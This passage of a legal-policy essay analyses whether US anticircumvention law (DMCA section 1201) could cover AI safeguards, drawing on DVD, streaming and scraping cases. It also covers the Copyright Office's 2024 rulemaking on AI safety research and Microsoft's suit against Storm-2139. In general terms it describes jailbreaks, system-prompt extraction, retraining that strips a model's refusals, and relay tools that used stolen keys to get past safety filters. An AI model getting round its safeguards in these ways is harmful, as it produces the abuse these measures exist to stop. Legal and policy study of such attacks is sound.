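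RealNetworks protected streams in two ways. Its servers sent a file only to its own player, which identified itself through an exchange called the Secret Handshake. Each file also carried a setting called the Copy Switch, which determined whether the player let the user save a copy. The Streambox VCR imitated the player closely enough to pass the handshake and ignored the switch. It could also download unprotected files from ordinary web servers, but the judge considered only the part of the program that got past the handshake. That part had no significant commercial purpose except to reach and record protected streams, so the VCR failed both the design test and the commercial-use test.

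The other program, the Ripper, converted files already on the user's hard disk from RealNetworks' format into others such as MP3. Streambox produced evidence that owners of recordings would use the Ripper on their own material, for instance to edit it or to reach listeners with a different player. RealNetworks replied that the format was itself a protective measure because it kept people from making adapted versions. The judge found little evidence that anyone used the format for that purpose, and she let Streambox keep selling the Ripper.

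Like the Ripper, software that retrains a downloaded AI model works on files the user already has and has uses that its maker could prove with witnesses. But RealNetworks could not point to a lock inside the files the Ripper converted, whereas a model's trained refusals are in the file that the software changes.

RealNetworks became the defendant in 2008, when film studios sued it over RealDVD, a program that copied a film from a DVD to a computer so that the owner could watch it without the disc. On the same day, RealNetworks asked a court to declare the program lawful. Studios encrypt DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS), and an industry body licenses the keys to companies that make players. RealNetworks had paid about $30,000 for a license. Under CSS, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum & Order* (2009), the drive stays locked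 until a licensed player authenticates itself, and decryption fails if the disc is not in the drive.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that RealDVD circumvented this protection by playing films from the hard disk, and that a licence to make players did not permit this. RealNetworks had tried to prevent piracy by adding its own encryption and limiting each copy to a few computers, but these measures did not make the product lawful. Patel accepted that a person who stores a backup of their own DVD may well be making fair use of it, but held that the seller of the backup program could not rely on the customer's fair use.

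The RealDVD ruling is a worse precedent for people who test AI safeguards than the ruling on Sima's boxes. The judge in the Sima case could say that home videos and colour controls had nothing to do with removing copy protection. Backing up a DVD depends on circumventing its copy protection, and RealNetworks lost even though that use was plausibly lawful. A law that copied the tool bans and relied on judges to protect safety testing would probably leave testers unprotected, so it would need an explicit exception for them.

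### Weak locks and mere requests

CSS was weak encryption with a 40-bit key, and in 1999 a Norwegian teenager and others released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. The studios sued Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600* and had posted the program on its website. The defence argued that such a weak cipher did not "effectively" control access. Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected this argument in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), reasoning that the law would otherwise protect only unbreakable measures, which don't need its protection. He interpreted the statute to mean that a measure is effective if it controls access when it works as designed.

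Other judges agreed that a protection measure can count under the law even if people can get around it. Streambox had pointed out that anyone could record a stream as it came out of the computer's speakers, and the judge answered that the Copy Switch still hindered perfect digital copies. In a 2004 case against 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software, the company argued that the keys to CSS were widely available online. The judge replied that a deadbolt is still a lock even if burglars can buy skeleton keys.

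The law is now fairly clear on the weakest safeguards, which only ask users to stay away. One example is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated programs, or crawlers, should leave alone. Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, sued OpenAI for ignoring such files while it collected training data. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025, in a ruling that Barry Sookman, a Canadian copyright lawyer, quotes at length. Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. A crawler can reach the page without a password or any other process, so the file does not control access and ignoring it is not circumvention.

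Ziff Davis then asked to add allegations that reputable crawlers follow robots.txt by default and that OpenAI had deliberately reconfigured its own crawler to stop following it. Stein refused three days after his first ruling, because even on those facts the file affected a crawler only if the crawler's maker had chosen to make it follow the file.

Like robots.txt, Macrovision's pulses worked only on machines that reacted to them, yet the judge in the Sima case protected the pulses. But Congress had required new VHS recorders to react to them, while no law requires a crawler to read robots.txt. And many recorders reacted because of how their circuits worked, without anyone deciding to honour the signal.

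Under these cases, whether a safeguard counts as a technological measure depends on whether it works without the user's cooperation, and hardly at all on how strong it is. A request in a model's licence not to remove its refusals would not count. A separate filter that a developer publishes beside an open-weight model is close to such a request, because it does nothing until the user installs it. A filter on the provider's own computers would count even if it often failed. Trained refusals also work without the user's cooperation, so weakness alone would not disqualify them, though there are other problems with treating them as a technological measure.

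### Public pages that keep machines out

Many websites let anyone view a page but try to stop software from collecting pages in bulk. AI developers want such collections for training, which has led to litigation. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* (2026) counts more than twenty lawsuits by May 2026 over the automated downloading of YouTube videos and other web data.

YouTube gives each video two addresses, one for the page viewers see and one for the media file. YouTube hides the second behind a "rolling cipher" that changes periodically. Free programs such as yt-dlp find and save the file. The defendants say the cipher is at most a copy control, since everyone can watch the video anyway. If they are right, the ban on the act of circumvention does not apply to them.

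In 2022, a Connecticut judge ruled against Yout, a service that helps people download from YouTube, which had asked the court to declare it lawful. According to Chambers, the judge inferred an access control partly from YouTube's terms of service and its lack of a download button. That is thin evidence, because a missing button reveals little about what the software does. Yout appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Law360's *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc* records a hearing on 5 February 2024, at which one judge spoke of "big stakes". Van der Sar (2025) reported in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* that the two sides were still presenting arguments to the court in November 2025. No decision seems to have followed.

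Trial judges have meanwhile let similar claims go forward. In *Cordova v. Huneault*, a man accused other YouTube users of copying his videos with ripping tools and reposting them. Virginia DeMarchi, a California magistrate judge, ruled in January 2026 that he had "adequately pled" an access control (quoted in Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes*, 2026).

The most careful opinion so far concerns Suno, a company whose AI model generates music. Record companies led by UMG had sued it for copyright infringement, and during the exchange of evidence Suno disclosed that it had downloaded recordings from YouTube with yt-dlp and a related program. The companies asked to add a claim under the act ban. Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, allowed it on 18 August after drawing three principles from earlier cases:

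- A measure can control access even though many people get in by the authorised route.
- It does not control access if people can readily reach the work by another route without encountering the measure.
- A person who uses the authorised route without permission has not circumvented the measure.

On the first principle, free viewing on YouTube did not help Suno. Saylor reasoned that DVD encryption would still be an access control if studios gave away a licensed player with every disc. On the second, nobody had suggested a ready way to reach the recordings except through YouTube's player. On the third, he could not yet decide because it was unclear how the programs work. They might decipher the address with a key that YouTube issues, which could count as using the authorised route, or they might bypass the cipher.

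The third principle could leave a large gap in an AI law. It comes partly from a 2004 case in which a company got into a competitor's website with a password issued to somebody else. The judge held that the company had bypassed permission but not the access control itself. A California judge took the opposite view in *Actuate v. IBM* in 2010. Under the 2004 reasoning, a person who borrows an approved laboratory's login to use restricted functions of a hosted model might not have circumvented anything. The same argument could apply to many jailbreaks, which are typed into the text box that every customer uses. A drafter could avoid the argument by defining a bypass by its result rather than its method.

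Two judges considered another system, Google's SearchGuard, within eleven days of each other. SearchGuard sends a small test to an unfamiliar visitor's browser. A person's browser passes it automatically, while software that submits searches in bulk usually fails. SerpApi, a Texas company that sells search results to other businesses, allegedly got around it by making automated queries look as if they came from people.

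Google sued SerpApi in California, and the court ruled against Google on 20 July 2026. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) gives two reasons for the ruling. Some results pages contain nothing under copyright, so SearchGuard, Google's access control, protects no copyrighted work there. Other pages include images that Google licenses, but Google had not described any licence term showing that the images' owners had authorised it to use SearchGuard. The judge accepted that Google had adequately alleged circumvention, and Search Engine Journal reports her view that an access control need not be aimed narrowly at copyrighted material. Google amended its complaint and lost again in November. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the judge gave Google until 30 November to try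 again, and that she had not ruled scraping lawful.

In New York, Reddit sued SerpApi and Perplexity, an AI company that used SerpApi's service to find Reddit posts in Google's results. On 31 July, a judge let the main claims proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, the judge compared SearchGuard to a door that opens when it recognises a resident's face and stays shut for other visitors. The claim under the copy-control ban failed because SearchGuard does not affect what people do with a page once they have it.

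The judges reached opposite results more because the companies told them different things than because they disagreed about blocking bots. Reddit described contracts that limited how Google could use its posts and required Google to protect them. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* notes the weight the court gave those contracts. Both judges agreed that a company can sue without owning the copyright.

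An AI law could omit the authorisation requirement that caused trouble for Google, because a filter protects the public equally well whoever installed it. Companies often add their own filters to models that another developer released. Under wording like section 1201's, such a company might have to prove that the developer authorised each filter before anyone could enforce a ban on tools for defeating it.

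### Locks without infringement

Chamberlain made garage-door openers with a "rolling code", a signal that changed with each use so that a burglar could not record it and play it back. Skylink sold a cheaper universal remote that opened the same doors without using the rolling code. Chamberlain sued under the ban on tools that bypass access controls, arguing that the code controlled access to the copyrighted software inside its opener.

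In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink because homeowners who had bought a garage door opener were entitled to run its software, and opening the garage infringed no copyright. The court held that a plaintiff under section 1201 must show a reasonable relationship between the access a tool provides and the rights copyright law protects. Without that requirement, a manufacturer could put a small amount of copyrighted code behind a trivial access control and use federal law to keep rival accessories off the market. The court read section 1201 as creating a new basis for liability but not a new property right. It also relied on section 1201(c)(1), which preserves fair use and other limits on copyright.

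Eight weeks later the Sixth Circuit reached a similar result in a case about printers, but for a different reason. Lexmark's printers ran an authentication sequence with a chip on each toner cartridge, and Static Control sold chips that let other companies' cartridges pass. In *Lexmark v. Static Control*, the court lifted an order against those chips because the sequence controlled whether the printer would work but did not control access to its program, which anyone who bought a printer could read straight from its memory. This opinion is the source of the back-door lock comparison that Sima's supporters used on appeal and that many later judges have borrowed. One judge, Gilbert Merritt, would have gone further and required proof that the chip's purpose was piracy.

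The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, declined to follow *Chamberlain* in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold Glider, a program that played the early levels of the online game *World of Warcraft* for the customer. Blizzard, the game's publisher, used software called Warden to detect such programs and keep them off its servers, and MDY changed Glider to escape detection. By September 2008 it had sold about 120,000 licences. The court found that players who used Glider broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright, yet it still held MDY liable under the ban on tools that circumvent access controls.

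The court relied mainly on the statute's text. The access-control provisions refer to a measure that controls access to a copyrighted "work", while the copy-control provision refers to one that protects a "right of a copyright owner". Congress had also banned the act of circumvention only for access controls, which suggested to the court that Congress meant to give owners a separate right to prevent access. *Chamberlain* better explains the problems that arise when that right has no limit, but *MDY* fits the statute's wording more closely. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement, and the judge in Reddit's case avoided it by finding a sufficient link to infringement.

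*MDY* also treated parts of the game differently. The game's code and its individual images and sounds were on the player's own disk, and a player could open them without going through Warden, so the court, following *Lexmark*, held that Warden did not control access to them. It held that Warden did control access to the live game world, which existed only while a player was connected to Blizzard's servers. A hosted AI model is like the live world, and an open-weight model is like the files on the disk. Warden is also one of the few measures in these cases that looked for misuse by otherwise legitimate customers, as an AI provider's account checks do.

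Of the measures in these cases, Chamberlain's rolling code is the closest to a safety measure. It protected houses from burglars, and the court refused to let copyright law be used for that purpose. A statute written for AI safeguards would not need to rely on copyright law, but its drafters would still have to choose between the two approaches. If they required a link to actual harm, enforcers would have to trace a tool to something a user did with it, which is often impossible. If they required no link, a tool that bypassed an overcautious filter so that a model would answer a nurse's question about drug doses would be as unlawful as one used to get instructions for making nerve agents. A possible compromise is to cover only safeguards against listed harms, without requiring proof that the harm happened.

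### When code is speech

Corley appealed the order barring him from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed with him that computer code is speech, because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. But code also makes a computer do something, and the court held that the tool ban targeted that function, so DeCSS would be unlawful whatever opinion its author meant to express.

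The ban therefore faced only intermediate scrutiny, the test for laws that restrict speech as a side effect of regulating something else. The government had to show that the ban served a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and did not burden speech substantially more than that interest required. The court accepted preventing piracy of digital films as such an interest, and upheld the order against linking for similar reasons. Corley also argued that the ban deprived the public of fair use. The court answered that the Constitution does not guarantee fair use of a film by the best available technical method, and that a critic could still record the screen with a camera. The ruling did not stop other people from copying DeCSS.

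In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit refused to block enforcement of the Act against Matthew Green and Andrew Huang while their case went on. Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to publish a book about security research. Huang, an inventor, wanted to distribute a device, and the code for it, that would let people save and edit protected high-definition video. The government had conceded that the Act did not forbid Green's book. The court judged Huang's code by what it did on a computer, regardless of what it communicated to a reader, which was much the same reasoning as in *Corley*.

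The 2024 ruling rejected a broader challenge to the statute. The plaintiffs argued that section 1201 was unconstitutional on its face because it prevented so much fair use, and that the exemption rulemaking gave officials the power to license speech in advance. To win on the first argument, they had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications were substantial compared with its legitimate ones. They had not done so, since many ordinary applications of section 1201 concern conduct or piracy. The court rejected the licensing argument because the rulemaking decides who may break a digital lock and does not single out expression. People whose own speech the law restricts can still bring narrower challenges.

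This reasoning fits a program that removes the refusals from a downloaded model well. The code may express its author's ideas, but the law could address what the program does when someone runs it. Jailbreaks are harder to fit because many are ordinary English sentences whose effect depends on a model processing their meaning. It is not obvious how a court would separate their function from their content.

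Another weakness of these precedents is that section 1201 applies to a lock on any film, whatever the film is about. An AI law would probably list forbidden outputs, such as instructions for a biological weapon or sexual images of real people. Opponents would say that it therefore regulates speech by subject matter and must pass strict scrutiny, a much more demanding test. The government could reply that the law regulates what a tool does to a safeguard, and it would have a stronger interest to defend than film studios' revenue. Neither *Corley* nor *Green* settles that argument. The concession about Green's book suggests that it would be prudent to exempt research papers that describe an attack.

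### Whether the law now protects product design

Critics of the YouTube rulings think section 1201 has shifted from protecting works to protecting how companies build websites. McCarthy, in *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"*, a guest post on a law professor's blog, points out that nearly everything on the web passes through rotating tokens, encryption or limits on how fast a visitor may load pages. If each of these is an access control, ordinary data collection starts to look unlawful by definition. McCarthy mainly objects that the judge in *Cordova* never looked for a limit on the law's reach, as the judges in *Chamberlain* had. In its *Yout amicus* (2023), GitHub, a site where programmers share code, asks how anyone can circumvent an access control on a video that is publicly accessible. GitHub had itself taken down youtube-dl, a program for saving YouTube videos, in response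 to a demand, then reversed the decision after learning more about how the program worked.

Copyright owners answer that a right to watch a stream is not a right to download the file, which is how Van der Sar summarises the position of the RIAA, the record companies' trade association, in the Yout appeal. The RIAA (2024) argued that the law covers technology that restrains a user's ability to access a work. Google complains in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* that SerpApi takes content that Google has paid to license and resells it.

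The owners probably have the stronger case under the statute as written, because its definition of an access control does not depend on why the company built it. But the critics are right that, at least where courts apply *MDY*, a company can change what its visitors may lawfully do by changing its software, even if none of them infringes a copyright. AI providers redesign their products far more often than film studios changed the DVD, so a ban that protected every restriction in a chatbot would give them a good deal of power to decide what users may lawfully do.

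### Early rulings and absent defendants

Most of these decisions came before the evidence was tested at trial. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Judges who granted preliminary injunctions, as in the Sima case, considered some evidence but only predicted who would win.

| Case | Stage of the ruling | Who won at that stage |
|---|---|---|
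| Streambox, 2000 | Preliminary injunction | RealNetworks on the VCR, Streambox on the Ripper |
| *Corley*, 2001 | Appeal after trial | Film studios |
| *Chamberlain*, 2004 | Appeal from judgment without trial | Skylink |
| *Lexmark*, 2004 | Appeal from preliminary injunction | Static Control |
| RealDVD, 2009 | Preliminary injunction | Film studios |
| *MDY*, 2010 | Appeal after trial | Blizzard, for the live game world only |
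| *Green*, 2024 | Appeal from dismissal of the facial challenge | Government |
| Ziff Davis, 2025 | Motion to dismiss | OpenAI |
| *Cordova*, 2026 | Motion to dismiss | The video maker |
| Google v. SerpApi, 2026 | Motion to dismiss, twice | SerpApi |
| Reddit v. SerpApi, 2026 | Motion to dismiss | Reddit, on most claims |
| Suno, 2026 | Request to amend the complaint | Record companies |

The cases are also a skewed sample of toolmakers. Streambox, RealNetworks, Skylink and MDY all sold products under their own names. Corley published a magazine, and SerpApi has about 42 employees and an office in Austin. A plaintiff could find each of them, sue, and hope to collect damages or enforce an order. An anonymous programmer abroad who gives a tool away seldom appears in reported cases, so a count of court victories would exaggerate how often the bans are enforced against toolmakers.

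In the Suno case, the plaintiffs instead brought their new claim against the company that used yt-dlp, under section 1201's ban on the act of circumvention. If Congress had banned only the supply of tools, Suno would have faced no section 1201 claim for its downloads. An AI law limited to toolmakers would likewise not cover a company that downloaded a free program and used it to remove a model's refusals.

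## Section 1201 applied to AI safeguards: the Copyright Office and Microsoft's lawsuit

Unlike those rulings, two other proceedings concerned safeguards against harmful AI output. In 2024 the Copyright Office considered whether researchers needed an exemption from section 1201 to test AI models, which led it to consider whether bypassing a model's safeguards is circumvention at all. Two months after the Office reported, Microsoft sued a group that allegedly sold access to its AI services through stolen accounts and tools for bypassing the safeguards. Microsoft relied on both the act ban and the tool ban.

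### The petition for a research exemption

Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models, but only to study bias. HackerOne, two policy groups and researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford asked for a broader exemption for "trustworthiness" research, which would also cover discrimination, copyright infringement, sexual imagery and other harmful output. Weiss endorsed the broader exemption. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

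The opponents were an association of app developers, the bodies that license encryption for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of film, music, video game and news companies. They called the proposal too broad because it might cover any television or disc player with AI features. They also argued that the supporters hadn't identified a lock they needed to break, and that the real obstacle was the contract users accept when they open an account. Copyright owners usually want section 1201 read broadly, as the record companies do in the YouTube cases. Here a narrow reading helped them oppose the exemption, because researchers wouldn't need one if the law didn't apply to them.

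Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, largely agreed with that argument. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), dated 18 October, she accepted that the research was valuable and probably infringed no copyright, but recommended refusing the exemption because it would not help researchers. Even with an exemption, a provider could close the account of a researcher whose work it disliked, and would not have to reopen it. She also found it unlikely that the research involved circumvention. The Librarian of Congress granted no exemption.

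Perlmutter limited her analysis to hosted models. The supporters had cited research on open-weight models but had not shown that section 1201 hindered that research. One of their papers explained that independent testing concentrates on Meta's open models because a researcher who runs the model locally has no account to lose.

The evidence about hosted models was also thin. Midjourney, an image-generation service, had twice banned a researcher who was studying whether it reproduced copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, and the record contained no sign that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim. The academics reported a general fear of liability but could not name a project that anyone had abandoned because of the statute.

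### What the Office placed outside section 1201

The supporters listed three kinds of barrier: account requirements, limits on how often a person may use a model, and safeguards against harmful output. Perlmutter considered each in turn. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, had already given her its view.

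| What a person does | Copyright Office | NTIA |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks a login system | Could violate section 1201 | Could violate section 1201 |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Outside section 1201 | Outside section 1201 |
| Avoids a usage limit by spacing out requests or changing internet address | Probably outside | Probably outside |
| Uses a jailbreak prompt | Probably outside | Sometimes inside |
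| Retrains a model so that its refusals weaken | Probably outside | No separate view |

The Office had no doubt that a login system is an access control. But a researcher who opens a second account or borrows a colleague's gives the system a valid credential, which is all it requires. Perlmutter relied on the 2004 ruling about a password issued to someone else and wrote that most district courts take the same approach. The researcher may have broken the provider's terms of service, but that is a matter of contract.

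The statute describes a measure that requires people to supply information or go through a process, but usage limits require them to refrain from doing something. A researcher who waits longer between requests is complying with the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do this. On changing internet addresses, Perlmutter cited a court that rejected a claim about blocked traffic because visitors could still reach the website through other internet providers.

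Her findings on safeguards matter more for an AI law. She considered external filters, hidden instructions that the provider adds to each prompt, and the training that teaches a model to refuse. She found that none of them requires a user to supply information or go through a process to gain access, and that a "near infinite variety of prompts" gets past the filters and produces an answer. She also doubted that a jailbreak would circumvent the safeguards even if they were access controls, because nothing in the record indicated that the system processes a jailbreak differently from any other prompt.

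The point about the variety of prompts is not very convincing. Google's SearchGuard lets almost every human visitor through, and a judge still treated it as an access control. A filter similarly lets ordinary prompts through and stops others. In one test that the U.S. Copyright Office cited, a filtering system blocked 97% to 99% of harmful requests and only 2% to 5% of helpful ones. That system distinguished between them quite well, and courts have protected much weaker measures.

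A better reason to doubt that a filter is an access control is that it's hard to say what copyrighted work it keeps people from reaching. The answer a user gets by bypassing a filter didn't exist until the model generated it, unlike the pages behind SearchGuard. Perlmutter called the record on this point thin and did not try to settle the question.

The academics had cited a study in which further training weakened a model's refusals, sometimes unintentionally. Perlmutter thought that a section 1201 claim would face "several challenges" and that trained refusals were unlikely to be an effective control. The accidental cases give courts a practical reason to agree with her. Section 1201's ban on the act of circumvention doesn't mention intent, so if weakening a refusal counted as circumvention, a firm that retrained a model on tax law could violate the statute without knowing it had weakened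 the model's refusals.

The rulemaking could not have exempted tools, but its reasoning affects them too. The ban on tools for defeating access controls uses the same definitions of circumvention and access control as the ban on circumvention itself. If typing a jailbreak is not circumvention, a program that writes jailbreaks is not a circumvention tool, even if it has no other use.

Judges don't have to follow the Office, and Perlmutter tied most of her findings to the record in front of her. She had no reason to consider software sold to remove safeguards, because the petition was about research. Still, a company suing the seller of such software under section 1201 would have to explain why the agency that administers the exemptions was wrong.

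### NTIA's disagreement over jailbreaks

NTIA recommended granting the exemption. In its letter of 24 September 2024 to the U.S. Copyright Office, it agreed that account rules and usage limits fall outside section 1201. It warned that otherwise people who opened a new account on any online service after a suspension could be liable, and ordinary disputes between websites and their users might become criminal matters.

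NTIA disagreed about some jailbreaks. Copyright may protect a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a provider writes for its model. NTIA reasoned that if the provider has trained the model not to reveal the prompt, a user who extracts it with a jailbreak has circumvented an access control. Perlmutter replied only that jailbreaking, as the record described it, was unlikely to involve circumvention.

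NTIA probably has the better argument about system prompts, because in its example the safeguard keeps an existing work from the user. Companies have a commercial reason to make the same claim. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, did so in a 2025 suit accusing a competitor, Pathway Medical, of using prompts to extract the tool's hidden instructions. But while NTIA's reasoning would protect a company's instructions from a rival, it would do little to prevent dangerous output. A jailbreak that produced a recipe for a nerve agent would be lawful under section 1201 unless it also exposed a copyrighted work.

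The two agencies also differed on whether terms of service made an exemption pointless. NTIA noted that breaking a user agreement may have far milder consequences for a researcher than a section 1201 claim, so the statute can deter research that a contract alone would not. That is a fair point, but it assumes that researchers have some reason to expect such a claim, and Perlmutter had found no example of one.

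As a fallback, NTIA asked the Office to interpret the existing exemption for security research to cover some work on harmful output. Perlmutter declined. Nobody had petitioned to widen that exemption, and it requires either a lawfully acquired device or the permission of the computer's owner or operator. People testing a hosted model against the provider's wishes do not have that permission. She also had reservations about letting people circumvent controls on other companies' servers, where each answer costs the provider money.

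NTIA did get the explicit statement it had asked for of what lies outside section 1201. If a provider threatens researchers, they can now cite a federal agency's opinion that opening another account is not circumvention and that jailbreaking probably isn't either. Perlmutter said that an unnecessary exemption might have done harm by implying that anyone outside its terms was breaking the law. She invited researchers to return in the next rulemaking, which is now under way, if they could show that section 1201 itself was obstructing them.

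### Microsoft sues Storm-2139

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. A customer's software identifies itself with an API key, a 52-character string that serves as a password. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' keys to make prohibited images. It alleges that the defendants stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and made thousands of harmful images, some of them sexual images of celebrities.

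The defendants allegedly supplied a program for requesting images and a service that relayed the requests to Microsoft under a stolen key. The program also had features aimed at Microsoft's safety filters. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides its members into people who created the tools, people who adapted and supplied them, often for payment, and people who used them to make images.

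Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records that Microsoft filed the suit on 19 December 2024 in federal court in Virginia. At first Microsoft could not name any of the ten defendants. The amended complaint, dated 27 February 2025, named four people who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A fifth alleged supplier seemed to be in Austria, and three alleged users seemed to be in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. Microsoft had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign police.

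### What Microsoft says the defendants circumvented

Two of Microsoft's seven claims rely on section 1201. The others are for computer intrusion, misuse of Microsoft's trademark, racketeering, trespass and interference with customers' contracts.

Microsoft's first section 1201 claim is under the act ban. It relies on copyright in Microsoft's own Azure software, including the programs that handle requests and those that run the filters, rather than in the image model, which OpenAI made. Computer programs can have copyright and Microsoft wrote these, though its description of the filters as creative works that reflect "artistic and safety considerations" may sound strained.

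The main access control in this claim is the system that checks API keys. Microsoft alleges that the system requires authenticating information, supplied with the company's authority, before anyone can reach the Azure software. This closely follows the statutory definition of an access control. Microsoft mentions the filters only at the end of the allegation, where it says the defendants circumvented the filters' "normal operation" and so reached parts of the software that would otherwise have been closed to them.

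The stolen keys were genuine, and under the rule Perlmutter described two months before the suit, using a valid credential without permission is not circumvention. Microsoft therefore also alleges that the defendants manipulated their requests to imitate those of real customers and redirected the results. A judge could treat that as technical circumvention, or could follow the California ruling in *Actuate* and find that using a credential without authorisation is enough by itself.

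The claim about filters is weaker. Microsoft would have to show that someone whose request gets past a filter gains access to copyrighted software, though that person receives only an image. Microsoft could have made better use of its approval system. Only customers it has approved can take full control of the filters, so a person who gets unfiltered images without approval is using something Microsoft reserves for certain account holders. The approval requirement looks more like an ordinary access control than the filter the Copyright Office had in mind. The complaint describes the approval system in its background section but does not rely on it in the section 1201 claims.

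In its second claim, under the tool ban, Microsoft pleads the design test, alleging that the suppliers provided technology and services "primarily designed and produced" for circumvention. It does not plead the commercial-use or marketing tests, although it elsewhere accuses the suppliers of giving customers detailed instructions for making harmful images.

Microsoft brings only the first claim against the alleged users and only the second against the defendant in Hong Kong, who allegedly supplied a version of the relay software but is not accused of breaking into Azure. A tool ban is useful here because it covers suppliers who leave the break-in to their customers. But Microsoft says that the Hong Kong version targeted Google's service, so it would still have to show how that software circumvented Microsoft's own access controls.

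For each claim, Microsoft seeks statutory damages as an alternative to its actual losses. It alleges at least 2,500 violations, which would produce these totals at the statutory limits:

- At the minimum, 2,500 violations at $200 each come to $500,000 per claim.
- At the maximum, 2,500 violations at $2,500 each come to $6.25 million per claim.

If a court granted both claims in full, damages would total between $1 million and $12.5 million. Violations of the act ban would be easier to count, because each request with a stolen key could be a separate act. In the tool claim, Microsoft alleges 2,500 "instances of willful trafficking", but it isn't clear what one instance is when the tool is a program anyone can download. Microsoft might instead count each performance of the relay service.

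### A website seized and defendants abroad

Microsoft quickly obtained a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that let it seize a website central to the operation. The filings became public on 10 January 2025. Microsoft then watched the group's discussions, in which members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were and blamed one another. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members emailed the lawyers to accuse other people.

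Microsoft presents this as evidence of a powerful deterrent. It shows that the suit worried some members, but not that people made fewer abusive images. Microsoft had also acted earlier without a court, by cancelling and replacing the stolen keys. It says their misuse would otherwise have continued beyond September 2024, three months before it sued.

Microsoft argued that the Virginia court had jurisdiction over people who lived abroad because the group's websites had .org and .net addresses, and the organisations that manage those addresses are based in the state. A group that used only foreign services would be harder to disrupt with a lawsuit like this. The complaint also describes source code in public repositories, and seizing a website doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

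Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a running list of the company's actions against cybercrime, says the operation cut off the group's revenue. The entry on the operation reports no judgment, arrest or payment. Another entry, on a case against sellers of phishing kits, does report that an Egyptian court imposed prison sentences in 2026.

A judgment for damages might not bring in much money anyway. In April 2026 a New York court ordered Anna's Archive, a shadow library that had not appeared in court, to pay $322 million to Spotify and several record companies. About $300 million of that was for circumvention. Bloomberg Law's *Spotify, Publishers Win $322 Million From Illicit Liberian Site* (2026) described payment as unlikely, but the court also ordered hosting companies and internet providers to shut the library's sites down. Such orders are probably more useful than damages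 against people who hide their names or live abroad.

If the Storm-2139 defendants also fail to appear in court, Microsoft could win without anyone arguing that using a stolen key is not circumvention or that the filter protects no copyrighted work. Such a judgment would carry little weight in a contested case. Microsoft may not have needed section 1201 for the seizure, since breaking into a company's computers with stolen credentials is a standard violation of the computer intrusion law.

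### Why open-weight models fit badly

Microsoft could cite an account check as its access control. A developer that publishes a model's weights has usually given up that protection, so it would have to argue that the model's trained refusals are the access control. That argument has several problems.

The first problem is that the refusals don't keep anyone away from a work, because a person who has downloaded a model already has all of it. The refusals withhold an answer, which doesn't exist until the model generates it. The developer is also unlikely to own the copyright in that answer, because American copyright law requires a human author.

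There may be an exception for text that a model has memorised. If a developer trains a model not to recite a song's lyrics, the refusal keeps users from an existing work. But the songwriter owns the lyrics, and section 1201 protects measures that operate with the copyright owner's authority. Google ran into a similar problem when it could not show that the owners of licensed images had authorised SearchGuard. Even if this argument succeeded, it would cover refusals to recite lyrics but not the refusals that matter most for safety.

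It is also unclear whether anyone owns copyright in the weights. People write the program that trains a model, but the training process calculates the weights, and a court might find too little human authorship in them. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that nobody has conclusively determined whether copyright protects generative models. Microsoft avoided the question by relying on the ordinary software around OpenAI's model. The developer of a downloaded model often can't do the same, because users can run the weights with software that other people wrote.

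Even if copyright covers the weights, many developers release them under licences that allow modification, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which gives a user who removes the refusals a simple defence. Some developers instead use licences that list forbidden uses, and they could add a term against removing safeguards. A user who broke that term might lose the defence, but the developer would still have to identify an access control, and under the Office's reasoning a contract term is not one.

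A developer could invoke the other tool ban, on tools for defeating copy controls, because a copyright owner's rights include making adapted versions of a work, and a model with its refusals removed is arguably an adapted version. But the refusals don't prevent anyone from adapting the model. They affect how the model responds to users, and retraining software can change the weights without prompting it.

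## What happened to the supply of banned tools

People who want a banned tool may still get it after its seller loses in court. Enforcement can affect supply in three ways. It can remove a product from shops, so that buyers have to search for it. It can delay the release of a working tool. It can also eliminate the capability, so that nobody can do what the tool did. Copyright owners have often removed products from shops and have sometimes delayed working tools, but they didn't eliminate the capability in any of the best-known cases since 1999.

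### Copying DVDs after *Corley*

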